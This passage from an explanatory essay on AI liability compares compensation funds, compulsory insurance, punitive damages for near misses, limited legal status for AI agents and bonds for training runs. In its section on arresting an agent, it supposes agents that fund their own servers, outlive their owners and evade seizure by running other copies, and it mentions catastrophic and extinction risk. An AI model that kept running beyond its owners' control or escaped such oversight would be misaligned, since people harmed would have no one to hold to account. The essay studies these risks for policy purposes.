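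But the fund can afford to pay for ghost ships only while they are rare. The Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that delegations at the fund's November 2025 meeting worried that a growing fleet of unsafe and uninsured tankers threatened its finances. The levy also depends on members' honest reports of the oil they receive, and 30 members had not filed all of theirs. If a country falls two years behind, the fund delays paying its government's claims, which puts pressure on officials without delaying payments to fishermen.

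### Who would pay for AI

A similar scheme for AI would need its own operators and levy payers. The table gives the most plausible candidates.

| Route | Closest to a plant operator | Closest to an oil receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised run | The coordinator | Chip makers and large cloud companies |
| Composite system | The builder who sells it | The model vendors |
| Swarm | Nobody, unless the agents depend on a central site | Chip makers and hosting companies |

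A coordinator controls the run much as a nuclear operator controls a plant, but the nuclear operator has a licence and cannot move its plant abroad. If the law channelled all liability to an anonymous coordinator, it would protect the cloud companies and leave the hospital worse off. Channelling would make sense only if the coordinator had to prove its identity and insurance before the run began.

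Compensation is easier to arrange for composite systems, because a start-up that sells one can serve as the operator and a levy on the vendors would involve few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of general-purpose models.

Only the levy is promising for a swarm. A fund could pay the hospital without finding any of the five thousand owners, just as the oil fund paid without finding the Gulfstream's owners. The levy could also be small. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend some $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. A 0.03% levy on that spending would cover the hospital's $120 million, and a 1% levy would raise $4 billion a year, enough to match the second tier of the American nuclear pool in about four years.

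A levy on chips would make buyers such as weather forecasters pay for damage done by other people's AI agents, and it would miss hardware that people already own. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI risks at all, since AI doesn't clearly provide a public good in the way that vaccination does. An industry levy avoids most of that objection until the fund runs out and needs government money.

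Getting the right countries to join may be the larger obstacle. The main international oil-spill compensation fund has 123 member states, but the United States is only an observer, and China's membership applies only to Hong Kong. An AI fund with the same gaps would leave out most of the companies that could finance it.

### Compulsory insurance

A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $500,000. If it had to insure against the full loss, an accurate premium would be at least $100 million, and the start-up would have a strong reason to reduce the risk or abandon the project.

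*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear power liability system for developers of the most advanced AI models. They alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to carry insurance, and Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter rules.

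Whether insurers could do this is much less certain. Trout and colleagues include staff of large insurers and of a company that specialises in AI insurance, so they have reason to be optimistic about the market, but they describe serious obstacles. Past claims are a poor guide to future ones because the technology changes fast. Many existing policies cover AI losses only because nobody thought to exclude them, and insurers have begun adding exclusions.

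Insurers also worry about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $200 million. If all the customers rely on one model and a single defect causes every loss, it has a 99% chance of paying nothing that year and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average is the same, but the $10 billion payout could easily bankrupt the insurer.

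Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This is sensible for insurers, but it would leave the builder of a composite system uninsured against one of its main risks. Trout and colleagues think the industry could offer billions of dollars of cover for ordinary AI failures by 2030. For catastrophes, they suggest a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, with the government paying for the largest losses.

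A mutual insurer works best when its members know and can inspect one another. The anonymous coordinator of a decentralised training run could hardly join, and thousands of hobbyists would be too many to inspect. Hosting companies could at least refuse large customers who had no insurance.

### Punitive damages for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has a proposal for harms too large for any insurer to cover. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he calls these harms "practically non-compensable". The category includes human extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and losses far beyond what a company and its insurers could pay. As he understood it, the largest insurance policies at the time covered about $10 billion.

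Since nobody could collect damages after such a disaster, Weil wants courts to charge for the risk earlier. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that could have been much worse, its developer would pay for the actual damage plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

One of his examples is a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value that American regulators use, the expected harm is

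1/10,000 × 1 million × $10 million = $1 billion.

The developer will pay only if a near miss occurs and someone sues. If the chance of that is one in ten, the punitive damages would have to be $10 billion for the developer to pay the full $1 billion on average. Weil would adjust the award according to how closely the two dangers are related, so that a developer pays more if preventing the small accident would also have helped to prevent the large one.

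American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. If the near miss were the hospital attack, punitive damages of $10 billion would be 83 times the hospital's loss. Jurors would also have to choose between experts who disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Weil replies that the estimates can be rough as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

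The awards could also become too large to collect. Weil's example includes a one in a million chance of extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, that adds $80 billion to the expected harm and $800 billion to the award. According to Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk on his framework, Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. But large punitive damages make insurance harder to obtain. Trout and colleagues, including Weil, note that limiting or banning such damages would make AI liability more insurable, and that scholars disagree about which policy is better.

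Some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability handles uninsurable risks poorly if warnings are unlikely. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he accepts that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He therefore wants the award to depend heavily on the connection between the small accidents and the catastrophic risk.

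Other scholars would give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard it mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly, according to Weil's reply to them, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Weil's best argument is that nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe. A regulator would have to specify those precautions, whereas liability gives the companies, which have most of the expertise, a reason to find them.

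This argument is persuasive when applied to a large company that expects to survive and face a lawsuit. It might also work for a cloud company that supplies a decentralised run. But a $10 billion award would not deter an anonymous coordinator any more than a $10 million one, and a swarm's owners might never learn that they had caused a near miss.

### Arresting an agent

If no human can be found, the remaining option is to take legal action against the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

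One proposal borrows from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and hear a claim against the ship itself. If the owners do not appear and pay, the court can sell the ship. Courts do this because the owner may be far away and hidden behind several shell companies while the ship is in the harbour, not because they think ships are conscious.

Leibo and colleagues similarly propose giving certain agents a limited legal status, with duties but not the full set of human rights. An agent would register before doing business and might have to deposit money. After a harmful act, a court could take its funds, cancel its registration or order its software "arrested". Companies that provide models would check the register and refuse to serve sanctioned agents.

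However, this could protect the humans behind the agent from liability. Leibo and colleagues discuss the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave an enslaved person to trade with and that capped what the owner could owe. They suggest a digital version that requires agents to hold capital or insurance. If an owner gave an agent $10,000 and the agent caused the hospital's loss, the hospital could recover at most $10,000 under such a cap. The owner could then start a new agent, much as dishonest directors close an indebted company and open another under a new name.

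Lawmakers could reduce the first danger by making the agent's liability additional to its owner's. The hospital could then take the agent's money immediately and still sue the owner if investigators found one. Leibo and colleagues propose addressing the second danger by giving agents permanent identities and recording which agent created which.

Software is also much harder to arrest than a ship, because a court that seized one copy of an agent could easily miss another. Even a ship can escape, as the tug that had abandoned the Gulfstream did in November 2024 after Angolan authorities arrested it for entering restricted oil fields. Leibo and colleagues rely on the companies behind the underlying models to refuse service, but that wouldn't stop an agent with its own copy of an open-weight model. A court could still seize any of the agent's money that it could reach.

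*Law at the Speed of AI* avoids giving agents legal status. Under its proposed registry, an agent without a clear owner could not register, and one that lost contact with its owner would lose its authority to act when its credentials expired. This would keep many ownerless agents out of systems that check credentials, and it wouldn't let anyone escape liability by shifting it to an agent. However, it would not compensate people harmed by an agent that had never registered.

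### Paying victims and preventing harm

A fund can compensate victims well and still make accidents more likely. Suppose 200 companies share all losses equally, and one of them could spend $100,000 on a precaution that would reduce expected losses by $10 million. That company would save only $50,000 in contributions, so it would lose money by taking the precaution.

The oil system limits this problem by making the shipowner and its insurer pay first. An AI fund could do the same, charge riskier companies more, and recover money from anyone it could prove was careless. But these measures only work if someone knows who was careless. When nobody can identify a swarm's owners, a fund that pays for the harm helps the victims but doesn't make the owners more careful.

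Compensation is impossible for the worst harms. If a superintelligence killed everyone, no one would be left to claim compensation, award it or pay it. The developers would die too, but as Weil observes, the prospect of their own deaths would not make them give proper weight to the deaths of the other eight billion people.

Defenders of liability reply that it can change developers' behaviour long before a catastrophe. A developer that expects to pay for every small accident, and heavily for near misses, may delay a risky model for six months until it can examine the model better. The delay could prevent a catastrophe for which nobody could ever have collected damages. However, this depends on developers expecting smaller harms to come first and somebody to find them.

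A government could require the coordinator of a large training run to get a licence and post a bond before starting. The coordinator would lose the bond for breaking safety rules, even if nobody was hurt. As with the deposits that Long considered for contributors, the bond would have to be large enough that the expected loss from cheating, given the odds of getting caught, exceeded the gain. Because the government would already hold the money, it could keep it even if the coordinator later disappeared.

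A bond large enough to deter a reckless company could also exclude universities and honest volunteers, and no bond could match the value of everyone's lives. A bond would have to be combined with inspections and the power to stop a run. It would also affect only people who needed permission, such as those renting thousands of chips. Someone who already has a capable model and a computer at home can start an agent without permission.
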